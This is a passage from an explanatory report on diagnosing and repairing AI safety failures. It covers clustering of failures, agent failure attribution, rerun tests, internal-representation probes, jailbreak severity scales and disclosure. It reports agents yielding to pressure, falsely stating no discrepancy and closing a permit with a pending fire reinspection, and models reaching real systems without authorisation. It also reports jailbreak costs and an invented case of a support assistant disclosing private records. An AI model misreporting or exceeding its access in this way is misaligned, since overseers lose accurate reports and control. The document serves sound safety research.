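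Finally, a language model writes a description of each group of failures. It receives a few failures from the middle of the group and some from the edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. These pairs show where the failure stops. In a privacy test, for example, a group might contain requests in which users claim to be couriers and ask for an address. If the tested model refuses almost identical requests without that claim, the description can name the courier claim as the likely problem instead of addresses in general.

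Huang and colleagues compared the groups from this search with groups of failures on the existing benchmarks.

| Model | Groups from existing benchmarks (average size) | Groups from ProbeLLM (average size) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 (30) | 10 (11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (60) | 19 (13) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 (114) | 11 (14) |
| Ministral 14B | 6 (25) | 18 (11) |

For Llama, both methods put about 240 failures into groups, so ProbeLLM didn't get more groups by finding more failures. A developer can investigate 19 small groups more easily than four large ones, if the groups are real.

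How failures are grouped depends partly on the clustering method. HDBSCAN left 32% to 50% of failures ungrouped, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues also repeated the clustering with 25 combinations of settings. Pairs of failures that shared a group under at least one combination did so under 55% to 82% of the combinations on average, again depending on the model. The researchers describe the groups as stable, but at 55%, almost half of the combinations would separate a typical pair.

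The number of failure groups found also depends on which model writes the questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had six groups of failures when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 11 when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. A developer who repeats the search after a repair should therefore keep the same writer and settings.

Human reviewers rated the group descriptions highly for faithfulness and usefulness. But even a useful description can name the wrong cause, because the language model that wrote it was given only questions and answers, not the tested model's training data or internal activity.

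ProbeLLM also uses only questions with checkable answers, such as coding problems. The same steps could sort unsafe responses into groups, but a safety judge would have to replace the answer key, and its false alarms could form their own groups. This could be helpful, because a person who reads a few responses from each group may discover that one group consists of the judge's mistakes.

### Finding the first unsafe decision

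An agent leaves a record of its messages, tool calls and results, but the record rarely marks the point of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts agents with traditional programs, which stop with an error message where something goes wrong. An agent can carry on and produce an unsafe result much later.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents in 1,072 simulated workplace scenarios. In each episode, which lasted at most four turns, another model played a user who pressed the agent to cut corners. For 170 episodes that their judge had labelled unsafe, the researchers then identified the trigger, the earliest unsafe decision or tool call, the boundary the agent crossed and what it should have done instead. Four main causes accounted for 143 of the 170 episodes.

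| Main cause | Episodes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reasoning about authority | 48 | Treating a pending approval as granted |
| Giving in to pressure | 40 | Leaving out evidence that the user doesn't want to see |
| Misreading the context | 29 | Taking a request for a list of old files as permission to delete them |
| Too little attention to consequences | 26 | Acting without checking for side effects |
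| Other causes | 27 | Drifting away from the original goal |

In one episode, an agent was reviewing a building permit. According to a summary, the building had passed every inspection, but the agent opened the original records and found that a fire-safety reinspection was still pending. The user urged it to rely on the summary. The agent wrote that it had found no discrepancy, and in the next turn it closed the permit.

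Jia and colleagues combine such episodes into failure profiles. The profile for misleading context, the type of scenario in the permit example, covers 12 episodes, and misreading the context was the main cause in 10 of them. Typically, the agent accepts a plausible summary or an outdated record as fact and makes a change based on it. The safe behaviour is to compare the claim with the original records and keep any uncertainty visible. The suggested safeguard is to block the change until the evidence has been independently verified. This profile is much more useful to a developer than the failure rate for these scenarios, which was 77.9%.

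The permit episode also shows that a diagnosis can be debatable. Jia and colleagues marked the closing of the permit in the third turn as the earliest unsafe decision. But the agent had already made a false statement in the second turn, and the user's next message built on it. Another reader could reasonably say the failure started in the second turn.

This choice affects one of the study's main findings, that 93 of the 170 failures (54.7%) began within the agent's first two turns. Jia and colleagues take this to mean that many failures emerge before any extended interaction. But episodes had at most four turns, so about half of the failures would begin in the first two even if every turn were equally risky. When the researchers allowed ten turns in a separate set of 180 scenarios, the unsafe rate rose from 43.3% to 49.4%, so the four-turn limit probably hides some late failures.

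The counts of causes also depend on which episodes the researchers chose. Llama 3.3 70B supplied 50 of the 170 episodes and 18 of the 48 attributed to weak reasoning about authority, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied only two. In five of the 16 scenario types, every episode received the same main cause. For example, all 13 failures in the "objective drift" scenarios were attributed to objective drift, which adds little information beyond the scenario's name. With more episodes of this type, objective drift would have been among the leading causes.

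*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports an agent test in which 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent through responses from online services. The paper warns that this does not show such responses are especially dangerous, because 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way.

Some of the 170 episodes may not have been failures. In a check of 160 episodes, individual human reviewers agreed with the judge's verdict 78.1% of the time. Jia and colleagues report no similar check of the causes, which are harder to judge than whether an episode was unsafe.

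### When a model explains the failure

Long records take people a long time to read, so developers often ask a language model to find the mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the chance that a method identifies that step. Agent accuracy, which matters when several agents work together, is the chance that it identifies the right agent.

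In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the best method identified the right agent 72.3% of the time but the right step only 50.0% of the time. The method in *FALAT* (2026) identified the right step in 46.0% of algorithm-generated records and 29.1% of a harder, hand-crafted set. The models and records differ, so the methods can't be ranked by these figures, but the results show that a model's explanation is often about the wrong step.

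The human labels used to check these diagnoses are uncertain too. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes human labels of the decisive step as costly and often ambiguous. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 human-labelled failures and considered the label uncertain in 14. Some records contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, two agents were both responsible. In seven cases, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the labels in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of its apparent errors may be faults in the labels.

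### Rerunning the agent to test a cause

Even a perfect reader of the record can't always distinguish a cause from something that merely happened before the failure. The stronger test is to change the suspected step and run the agent again. DoVer does this in four stages:

1. It divides the record into separate attempts at the task.
2. A language model proposes a faulty step in each attempt.
3. The software turns the proposal into a specific edit, such as a clearer instruction or a different plan.
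4. The agents keep everything before that step and continue from the edited version.

The hypothesis gains support if the task succeeds after the edit, and loses support if the agents follow the edit but the task still fails. DoVer turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the hypotheses and left the rest undecided. Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could repair the same failure, so a failure may not have a single cause.

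One successful rerun after editing an action is weak evidence that the original action caused the failure, because agents don't behave identically every time. If an agent would succeed in 40% of unchanged reruns, it has a 40% chance of succeeding after a useless edit. Edited reruns therefore have to be compared with unchanged ones. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called ReplayRCA that makes this comparison, using the original action as the control.

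Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a stricter standard, in which researchers restore the agent and its surroundings to a point partway through the run, change only the part of the history they blame for the failure, and let the same agent continue. Researchers should also measure whether the restored copy behaves like the original run. Several earlier methods rerun agents from intermediate points, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported this measurement.

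In one experiment, researchers restored copies from 24 saved states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always behaved like one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers restored this position as well, copies from all 24 states matched the original run. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the error. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such errors affect real agents.

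Researchers could test the permit episode this way. They would restore the state just after the agent wrote its false summary, then let the agent continue 20 times with that summary and 20 times with one corrected to mention the pending reinspection. If the agent closed the permit in 18 of the unchanged runs and three of the corrected ones, the false summary would be a cause of the closure. If the figures were 18 and 17, the user's pressure would be a more likely explanation, and the researchers could test that next by changing the user's message.

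Rerunning also shows whether an agent would have recovered from a mistake. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that editing a stored transcript can't show this, because the agent can't respond to the change.

### Examining the model's internals

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a representation. DeepScan, the companion to the testing tool DeepSafe, records these lists to see how the model arranges different inputs. One of its methods, X-Boundary, compares harmful inputs, safe inputs, and borderline inputs, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. It averages the representations in each set and measures the distances between the averages.

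| Measure | What the toolkit treats as better |
|---|---|
| Separation score: distance between the harmful and safe averages | Larger |
| Distance between borderline and safe inputs | Smaller |
| Distance between borderline and harmful inputs | Larger |

A model might refuse too many harmless requests if it places borderline inputs close to harmful ones, and it might miss dangerous inputs if it barely separates harmful inputs from safe ones.

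Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with too little or too much separation are less robust. They list 11 models in their set-up but name only one at each extreme. They report that Mistral Small 24B, with a separation score of 1.89, did poorly on Flames, a Chinese-language safety test. Gemma 3 27B, with a score of 2,998.57, did relatively poorly on SALAD-Bench, a broad safety test (71.93%), and on MedHallu, a test of medical hallucinations (39.87%).

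Two models are very little evidence for a general rule, particularly when the researchers use different tests to support each half of it. MedHallu also concerns medical knowledge more than resistance to attacks. The Flames result is unclear because Zhang and colleagues present 26.74% as poor performance, but their chart describes the measure as an attack success rate, which would mean the model resisted almost three-quarters of the attacks.

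The separation scores may not be comparable across models because they are raw distances, and models differ in the typical size of the numbers in their representations. Multiplying every number in a model's representations by 1,000 would also multiply its score by 1,000, without changing how much the harmful and safe inputs overlap. Gemma's score is about 1,600 times Mistral's, and some of that difference could be due to scale. Dividing the distance by the spread within each set would give a fairer comparison.

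The choice of safe inputs also affects the result. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) used a different internal measure on Llama 3.1 8B. The measure clearly distinguished harmful prompts from everyday requests, but its values for harmful and safe prompts overlapped substantially when the safe prompts touched on sensitive subjects, such as drug use in a story. A developer who tests only with everyday requests could easily overestimate how well the model recognises harm.

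DeepScan's other measures raise similar doubts. One estimates how much a model uses the same neurons, its small internal processing units, for both fairness and privacy. GLM-4.5-Air scored better on this measure than Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, but lower on overall safety. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's clear internal structure hasn't yet translated into safe behaviour. It is also possible that the measure doesn't predict safe behaviour well.

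A model may recognise harm and still fail to refuse. *HARC* (2026) distinguishes an internal direction associated with harmfulness from another associated with refusal, and reports that jailbreaks exploit the gap between them. A model can therefore have a good separation score and still give a dangerous answer.

To show that separation affects safety, researchers have to change it and measure the effect. *X-Boundary* (2025), the paper behind DeepScan's method, trains models to push harmful representations away from borderline ones. On three models, this reduced the success rate of one multi-turn jailbreak by more than 40%, while over-refusal on one test rose by no more than 5%. This is much better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, but it doesn't prove that the distance alone caused these changes, because training can change other things in the model too.

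A more direct test changes only the suspected components while the model is running. *SoK* (2025) describes one such experiment with 500 ordinary prompts, 500 openly harmful ones and 1,000 jailbreak prompts that had already succeeded. The ordinary prompts are needed to check whether the change makes the model refuse harmless requests.

### Diagnosis without the weights

An operator who uses a closed model through an API can still group failures, because grouping requires only prompts and responses. The operator can usually also read the agent's messages and tool calls, though the developer may hide some of the model's reasoning. The public normally sees only its own conversations.

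Reruns are less exact when the model runs on its developer's servers, because the operator can restore its own files and tools but can't control the randomness on those servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be unavailable for such models. The operator then has to repeat both the edited and the unchanged runs many times and compare how often each version fails.

DeepScan needs access to a model's weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model. Anyone with suitable hardware can use it on an open model, but a weakness in Mistral Small's representations provides little evidence about a closed model from another company.

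An operator could check the caller's context, the directory and the judge's label for the helpdesk failure without access to the weights. Missing training examples are harder to confirm. A pattern of failures in one language would make them a plausible cause, but access to the weights wouldn't be enough to confirm this, because developers often release open models without their training data.

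## How does a finding become a repair recommendation?

Once a team has a likely cause for a failure, it has to decide what to change, who should change it and what result would show that the change worked. These decisions belong in the record of the finding, next to the evidence. Otherwise a developer may receive a worrying transcript and not know how often the model behaves that way, or be asked to "improve privacy" without seeing any transcripts of the problem.

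### The record of a finding

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| What happened | The harm or near miss in a sentence or two, with a link to the full transcript |
| How often | Failures and attempts, such as "18 of 400", and the rule for counting them |
| Conditions | The kind of request, language, system prompt, tools, filters and effort by the attacker |
| Severity | The worst plausible result in plain words, and a level on a named scale |
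| Suspected cause | The likely fault, the evidence for it and the team's confidence in it |
| Affected versions | Versions that failed, versions that passed and versions that nobody tested |
| Proposed repair | A specific change and its expected side effects |
| Owner | One person with the authority to make the change |
| Closing test | The test, its size and the result that would close the finding |

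A finding should record what happened and why in separate fields, because later evidence often changes the suspected cause but rarely changes the observation. Confidence in the cause should be low if somebody has only read the transcripts, moderate if failing and successful runs differ in the suspected way, and high if a rerun that changed only the suspected cause removed the failure. When confidence is low, the best recommendation is usually a quick check of the suspected cause before any retraining.

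As with any pass threshold, the team should write the closing test in advance, before it starts the repair.

Anthropic's account of its models' unauthorised access to real computer systems contains much of what such a record needs. It traces all four incidents to an accidental internet connection. It also reports that the same outside partner had built the tests and that the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions. These details suggest at least two repairs, to be made by different parties. Whoever runs the test environment can cut its internet connection, and only Anthropic can train the model to stop when a target appears to be real.

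### Choosing the repair

Each kind of repair suits some causes better than others, and most of them have a cost for people who did nothing wrong.

| Repair | Cause it suits | Who can make it | Main cost | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further safety training | The model misjudges a whole class of requests | Developer | New examples, computing power and a full retest | Over-refusal, or worse results on another hazard |
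| Changed instructions | The model lacks a rule or some context for this product | Operator | A few hours of work | A longer prompt, and sometimes excessive caution on related topics |
| Input and output classifiers (filters) | Recognisable harmful requests or responses get through | Developer or operator | Extra computing power and delay | Some legitimate work gets blocked |
| Tool permissions enforced in code | An agent can reach data or actions that it shouldn't | Operator or toolmaker | Engineering time | Legitimate tasks fail if the permission is too narrow |
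| Monitoring | Failures are rare or only visible across many conversations | Developer or operator | Staff time and storage | Less privacy for users, and false alarms |
| Restricted access | An ability is useful to some people but dangerous if anyone can use it | Developer or operator | Checking applicants | Legitimate users wait or go without |
| No release | The risk is serious and no available repair is good enough | Developer or operator | Lost income and lost benefits to users | Users may choose a less safe product |

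The best guide to choosing a repair is often whether the harm comes from an action or from words. If an agent does harm through a tool, code can block the action regardless of why the model attempted it. If the harm is in the words, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm, no simple rule in code can recognise every case. The team then has to rely on model training, instructions or filters, and some failures will probably remain.

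The first version of the filters in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many harmful requests, but it refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. An updated version increased refusal rates by 0.38% and needed a moderate amount of extra computing power. If the 0.38% means percentage points, a product with a million harmless requests a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them.

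The number of false alarms also depends on where the filter's owner sets the boundary. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to harmless ones such as fixing a known flaw. The two groups in between are "dual use", or useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic blocks a large share of the low-risk dual-use requests and some harmless ones so that fewer dangerous requests get through. It calls this zone the safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An operator with a security product might reasonably want a narrower margin but can't change Anthropic's filters.

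Better access controls can reduce how much strict filters hinder legitimate users. Anthropic expects to block help with penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission, until it can better limit that help to legitimate users. It has also released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved users. Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and researchers who keep running into them may be able to apply for Mythos 5.1.

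The right repair also depends on the model's stage of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different safeguards for each stage: isolated computer environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and protections against large-scale misuse at public release. If an agent breaks out of its test environment during research, the urgent repair is a stronger environment, because a filter on the public product would come too late.

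Monitoring is the weakest choice when a single failure could be catastrophic, because staff may learn of the failure only after the harm is done. But it is often the only way to find a pattern that is visible only across many conversations, and it can show whether another repair still works months later.

### Deciding what to repair first

Priority depends mainly on how bad the failure could be, how easily someone can repeat it, and how many people are exposed to it. Suppose an operator has three open findings. Its chatbot gives people the wrong form about 2,000 times a month, and it gives dangerous advice about medicine doses about five times a month. The third finding is a jailbreak that gets serious help with a weapon. An outside expert took a week to find it, and nobody else is known to have used it.

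The operator would do better to rank the findings by severity first and use frequency to order failures of similar severity. The jailbreak needs at least a temporary block immediately, the medical advice comes next, and the forms can wait, although ranking by frequency alone would put them first. The jailbreak may also become much easier to repeat, because if the expert's method appears online, other people can copy in minutes what took a week to discover.

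*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models' safeguards, reports how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A price is easier to understand than a score of 3 out of 4, but it depends on the testers' skill and methods. A model that withstood the tests might still fail against a better-funded attacker.

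An operator can estimate exposure by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the failure rate in conversations like them. If 50,000 people a month ask a chatbot about medicine and 0.01% get a dangerous answer, that is five people a month. The rate should come from monitoring real use if possible.

Severity can also determine the deadline for a repair. When Anthropic's models find flaws in software, the company gives the software's maintainers some time before publishing the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this period from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others. Retraining a model could easily take longer than 30 days, so a similar deadline for model failures would often require a temporary repair, such as switching off a tool, while the developer works on a permanent one.

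### What a severity score leaves out

Published scales differ in what they score. Anthropic and 0DIN, a bug bounty programme (one that pays outsiders for reporting flaws), have each drafted a scale for single jailbreaks. Anthropic's is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, and 0DIN's is the JEF score, described in *Jailbreak Evaluation*. *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Akiri, Simpson and colleagues, 2025) scores whole models with a Risk Severity Index. The commercial tool described in Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* scores a complete AI system.

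| Scale | What gets a score | What determines the score |
|---|---|---|
| CJS, 0 to 4 | One jailbreak | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability |
| JEF, 0 to 10 | One jailbreak | The range of models and companies affected, the range of subjects, and how dangerous the responses are |
| Risk Severity Index | One model | Refusal rate and defect rate on harmful prompts |
| Palo Alto Risk Score, 0 to 100 | One AI system | Number and severity of successful attacks |

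On Anthropic's scale, capability gain means how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the jailbreak works on. Ease of weaponisation reflects how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

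Adding the scores requires a judgement about how much each one matters. A narrow jailbreak that gives experts serious help could get the same total as a broad one that gives them little help but is very easy to find. The first might justify restricting access, while a filter might be enough for the second. Anthropic lets assessors raise the calculated level but not lower it, so they can correct a total that seems too low. A report should therefore give the four scores, the calculated level, the final level and the reason for any increase.

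The lack of a quick repair is one reason Anthropic raises a jailbreak's severity level. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but two jailbreaks that could do the same harm may get different levels because one is harder to repair.

The baseline also involves judgement. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been serious, because the example assumes no other tool could. The same jailbreak today would score CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and an attacker would gain no additional ability. The model's behaviour is the same in both cases, so a developer who sees the level fall could wrongly conclude that a repair had worked.

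Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If each step meant five times the risk, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 25 times as serious as a CJS-2, and averaging the levels in a report would hide the critical cases. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Claude Opus 5.5, but if the system card uses the draft scale, testers could still have found several at CJS-3.

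Akiri and colleagues used their index to compare nine models, including two versions of DeepSeek V3, on harmful prompts in 24 categories. Any index that combines a refusal rate with a defect rate must weight one against the other, and the single score doesn't show the weights. The testers used some models through public chat websites, downloaded others and reached Claude Opus 4 through Anthropic's API. Differences in the index may therefore come partly from the websites' filters and instructions.

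Palo Alto Networks' tool runs each attack prompt several times but counts a successful attack only once, so an attack that works every time counts the same as an equally severe one that works once. The detailed table of attacks includes each response, so someone deciding what to repair first should check both the table and the score.

The industry may be moving towards a common scale for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has proposed a rating modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. The rating is based on the capability gained, the jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy. A common scale would help companies and governments discuss the same jailbreak, but assessors would still need to explain how they reached each score.

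### Generic advice

The advice on privacy failures in the sample TrustVis page is to refine prompts, add stricter filters and consider more training data. This is plausible, but it isn't enough to start work.

- It doesn't identify the failure. A model might repeat a home address from its training data, help someone track a former partner or read out a customer record, and these need different repairs.
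- It doesn't name an owner. An operator can change a system prompt, but only the developer can add training data.
- It doesn't put the repairs in order or mention their costs. A stricter filter might stop customers from seeing their own records.
- It doesn't include a closing test, so nobody can tell when the work is finished.

The advice also assumes the judges' labels are correct. People rejected nearly 18% of the judges' privacy flags for Vicuna-7b, so a filter trained on those flags would learn some of the judges' mistakes. Sun and colleagues say TrustVis warns users when people confirm few of the flags in a category, but the warning is about the model's safety rather than the judges.

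Palo Alto Networks' tool gives more specific advice because it bases its recommendations on the attacks that succeeded. It suggests settings for runtime security policies, ranks other measures by priority and displays the top three first. Users can correct a wrong verdict and recalculate the scores. The exported report keeps the original verdict and the correction, along with who made it and when, which makes it much easier to see why a finding disappeared. But the company also sells runtime security, so a customer should check whether changing a tool or an instruction would solve the problem more cheaply.

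RiskRAG's remedies, borrowed from the cards of similar models, can't reflect the cause of a particular failure.

### An invented case: the support assistant

Suppose a company tests its customer support assistant in 400 dialogues. In 18 of them (4.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.9% to 7.0%), the assistant reveals private records to someone who has no right to see them. The company adapted an open model, so it can change the weights as well as the tools.

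In 15 of the 18 failures, the assistant fetched the customer's record before checking the caller's identity. Fetching the record first may be the cause, but the assistant might also do this in most of its successful dialogues. The testers therefore check the order of the two steps in all 400 dialogues.

| What the assistant did first | Dialogues | Disclosures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched the record | 35 | 15 | 43% |
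| Checked identity | 365 | 3 | 0.8% |

Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Early fetching could still be a symptom of something else, such as pressure from an impatient caller. This hardly matters for the first repair, because the company can stop the tool from returning a record to an unverified caller regardless of what led the model to request it.

```
function get_record(session, customer_id):
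    if session.verified_customer != customer_id:
        log_denied_request(session, customer_id)
        return "identity not verified"
    return load_record(customer_id)
```

The login system sets `verified_customer` after the caller enters a one-time code. The model can't change this value, so a caller who talks the model into skipping the identity check still gets nothing. A new line in the system prompt would be quicker to add and could serve as a stopgap, but the model could ignore it. A response filter would also be a poor substitute, because an address looks the same whether it goes to the right customer or to a stranger.

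The permission check would not prevent the other three disclosures. In these, the assistant correctly verified one holder of a joint account and then read out private notes about the other holder. The tool has to return the joint record, and the notes are free text, so a simple rule can't reliably separate the two people's information. The better repair here is for the company to write training examples in which the assistant withholds notes about the other holder, and others in which it answers the caller's legitimate questions about the account. Without the second kind, the assistant might learn to refuse all questions about joint accounts. Three cases are very few, so the testers should first try more joint accounts to see what the failures have in common.

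A usable recommendation for the first repair could be as short as this:

> The record tool should return a record only after the login system has verified the caller as that customer. In version 2.3, the assistant fetched a record before checking identity and then disclosed it in 15 of 400 test dialogues. Severity is high because an address could help a stalker find someone. The engineer responsible for the record tool owns the repair. Customers who can't receive a login code will need help from a person.

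The closing test for both repairs uses 400 new dialogues with a similar mix of callers, written by people who haven't seen the training examples. Each test record contains invented details that appear nowhere else, so software can search the responses for them. A person also reads the responses for paraphrases. The company will close the findings only if there are no disclosures. It also runs a separate set of dialogues with verified customers to check that they still get help.

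Even a perfect result wouldn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the dialogues are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 400 is (1 − p)^400. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result:

(1 − p)^400 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 400 = 0.75%

Under the rule of three, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n after no failures in n tests. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 0.95% because it is two-sided and allows less chance of error at its upper end.

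The test is just large enough to check the second repair. The three joint-account failures were also 0.75% of the original dialogues. If that is their true rate, and the permission check works but the training has no effect, the new test has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one disclosure. However, even a good repair that lowers the true rate to 0.1% would fail about a third of such tests, because they would contain at least one disclosure.

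Whether 0.75% is low enough depends on the product. If the assistant handled 20,000 similar dialogues a month, that rate would mean 150 disclosures. The company would need about 3,000 dialogues without a failure to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%.

A smaller test is enough for the permission check. Engineers can call the tool directly with an unverified session, an expired session and another customer's session, and confirm that it returns no record each time. The code should behave the same way on every run, so a few well-chosen cases can be stronger evidence than hundreds of conversations with the model.

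### Tracking findings across versions

Updating the model, editing the system prompt or replacing a filter can undo a repair, so developers and operators need a permanent name for each finding. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest identifiers such as ASH-2025-0023 in their proposal for a Hazard-Aware System Card. Each identifier combines ASH, short for AI Safety Hazard, with the year of discovery and a running number. The identifiers resemble CVE numbers, which security staff use to refer to known software flaws.

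In the paper's invented example of a health chatbot, the dangerous advice about celebrity wellness trends receives the identifier ASH-2025-0142. Version 1.3 of the card adds it to the hazard log, a list of known potential harms. The change log connects the identifier to the new filter and system prompt, and links to an internal incident report. An operator can see which version contains the repair but not how well it worked, because the sample entry doesn't give the failure rate before or after the repair.

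A software patch usually either removes a flaw or doesn't, but a repair to a language model can only reduce the failure rate, for example from 5% to 1%. "Fixed" should therefore mean that the repaired version passed a stated test, and the card should include the result.

The support assistant needs two identifiers because its disclosures have two causes and two repairs. Its invented history might look like this:

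| Version | Early access to records, ASH-2026-0007 | Joint accounts, ASH-2026-0008 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Open, 15 disclosures in 400 dialogues | Open, 3 in 400 |
| 2.4, with the permission check | Closed after direct tests of the tool | Open |
| 2.5, with new training | Closed | Closed after no disclosures in 400 |
| 3.0, with a new underlying model | Closed after the same tool tests | Open again until a new test |

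The permission check still protects customers in version 3.0 because it is part of the tool. The new model never had the extra training, so the company can't assume that the joint-account problem is still fixed.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to produce the cards in a machine-readable format. An organisation could then automatically block a release if the card has no security contact, a hazard has no repair status, or the release uses an older filter than before. This check would catch forgotten work, but not findings marked as repaired without testing. Over several versions, the organisation could also use the records to identify recurring kinds of jailbreak that need a deeper repair than another patch.

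The proposal is weakest on who assigns the numbers. Without a central body, Sidhpurwala and colleagues would let each organisation assign its own, which they acknowledge could cause confusion and overlapping identifiers. The format doesn't include the organisation's name, so two companies could both use ASH-2026-0007 for unrelated hazards. Two companies building products on the same open model could also give a shared flaw different numbers. Adding the organisation's name would keep unrelated hazards from sharing an identifier, but companies would have to coordinate to avoid numbering the same flaw twice.

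### Reports from outsiders

Users and independent researchers also find failures, which they can report to Anthropic in several ways. The company's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats and a separate policy for ordinary security flaws. Researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws.

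These routes are narrow and unusual. Adam Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, so he has better contacts than most researchers. Even so, he finds that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set the timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

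A shared severity scale could narrow these disputes, but it could also give researchers a reason to publish jailbreaks. On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score. A researcher who reports a jailbreak privately may therefore get a lower severity rating, and perhaps a slower repair, than one who posts it online. A developer could avoid this by basing the repair deadline on how serious the jailbreak would be if it became public.

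An outsider's report should contain as much of the finding record as possible, particularly the model version, date, settings, transcripts, and numbers of attempts and successes. The outsider usually can't know the cause or who should own the repair. The developer should reply with an identifier, an owner, a severity level with reasons, and a date for the repair or the next update. Both sides should keep the working attack private until the repair is ready. For system cards, Sidhpurwala and colleagues likewise suggest making hazards and test methods public but sharing exact attack prompts only through trusted channels.

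## Do repairs based on assessments make models safer?

Published repairs have mostly reduced the failures they targeted, and some of the improvement has carried over to tests not used to design the repair. This record probably overstates how well repairs work, since developers have little reason to publish repairs that failed. A repair can also pass its retest and then fail with new users, new attackers or a different product.

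Even when a model improves after a repair, the diagnosis may have contributed nothing. A developer that retrains a model on a few hundred refusals might get the same improvement without knowing why the model failed. To find out whether the diagnosis helped, researchers have to compare repairs based on a diagnosis with repairs made without one.

### A repair guided by visual diagnosis

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) probably made the most direct comparison of this kind. Their visual tool, *NeuroBreak*, shows security experts how a model processes jailbreak prompts, first layer by layer and then neuron by neuron. They tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with five types of attack. One type uses jailbreaks written by people, and in the other four (AutoDAN, GPT-Fuzzer, TAP and GCG) software generates or alters the prompts. For each type, they used 100 prompts for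 diagnosis and repair and a separate 100 for evaluation. Before any repair, the most successful attack, AutoDAN, worked on 34% of prompts.

NeuroBreak uses a simple classifier at each layer to estimate how harmful the model's representation of a prompt is. The classifiers' accuracy was 76% in the weakest early layer and reached 93% in later ones. A chart of their estimates shows successful and failed attacks separating in the middle layers. NeuroBreak then picks out neurons that matter a lot when the model refuses a jailbreak but less in ordinary tasks.

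Three outside security experts took part in the case studies. One investigated how the model resists attacks, another why it sometimes fails, and the third reviewed their work. The first expert found that some neurons associated with harmful content also help sustain refusals, so a repair that suppressed all such neurons would probably have backfired.

The second expert compared the most harmful successful attacks with attacks the model had resisted. Some neurons pushed the model away from harmful content in the resisted attacks but towards it in the successful ones. The expert called them reversal neurons and made them the main target of the first repair. This repair used fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, to teach the model to answer successful jailbreaks with standard refusals.

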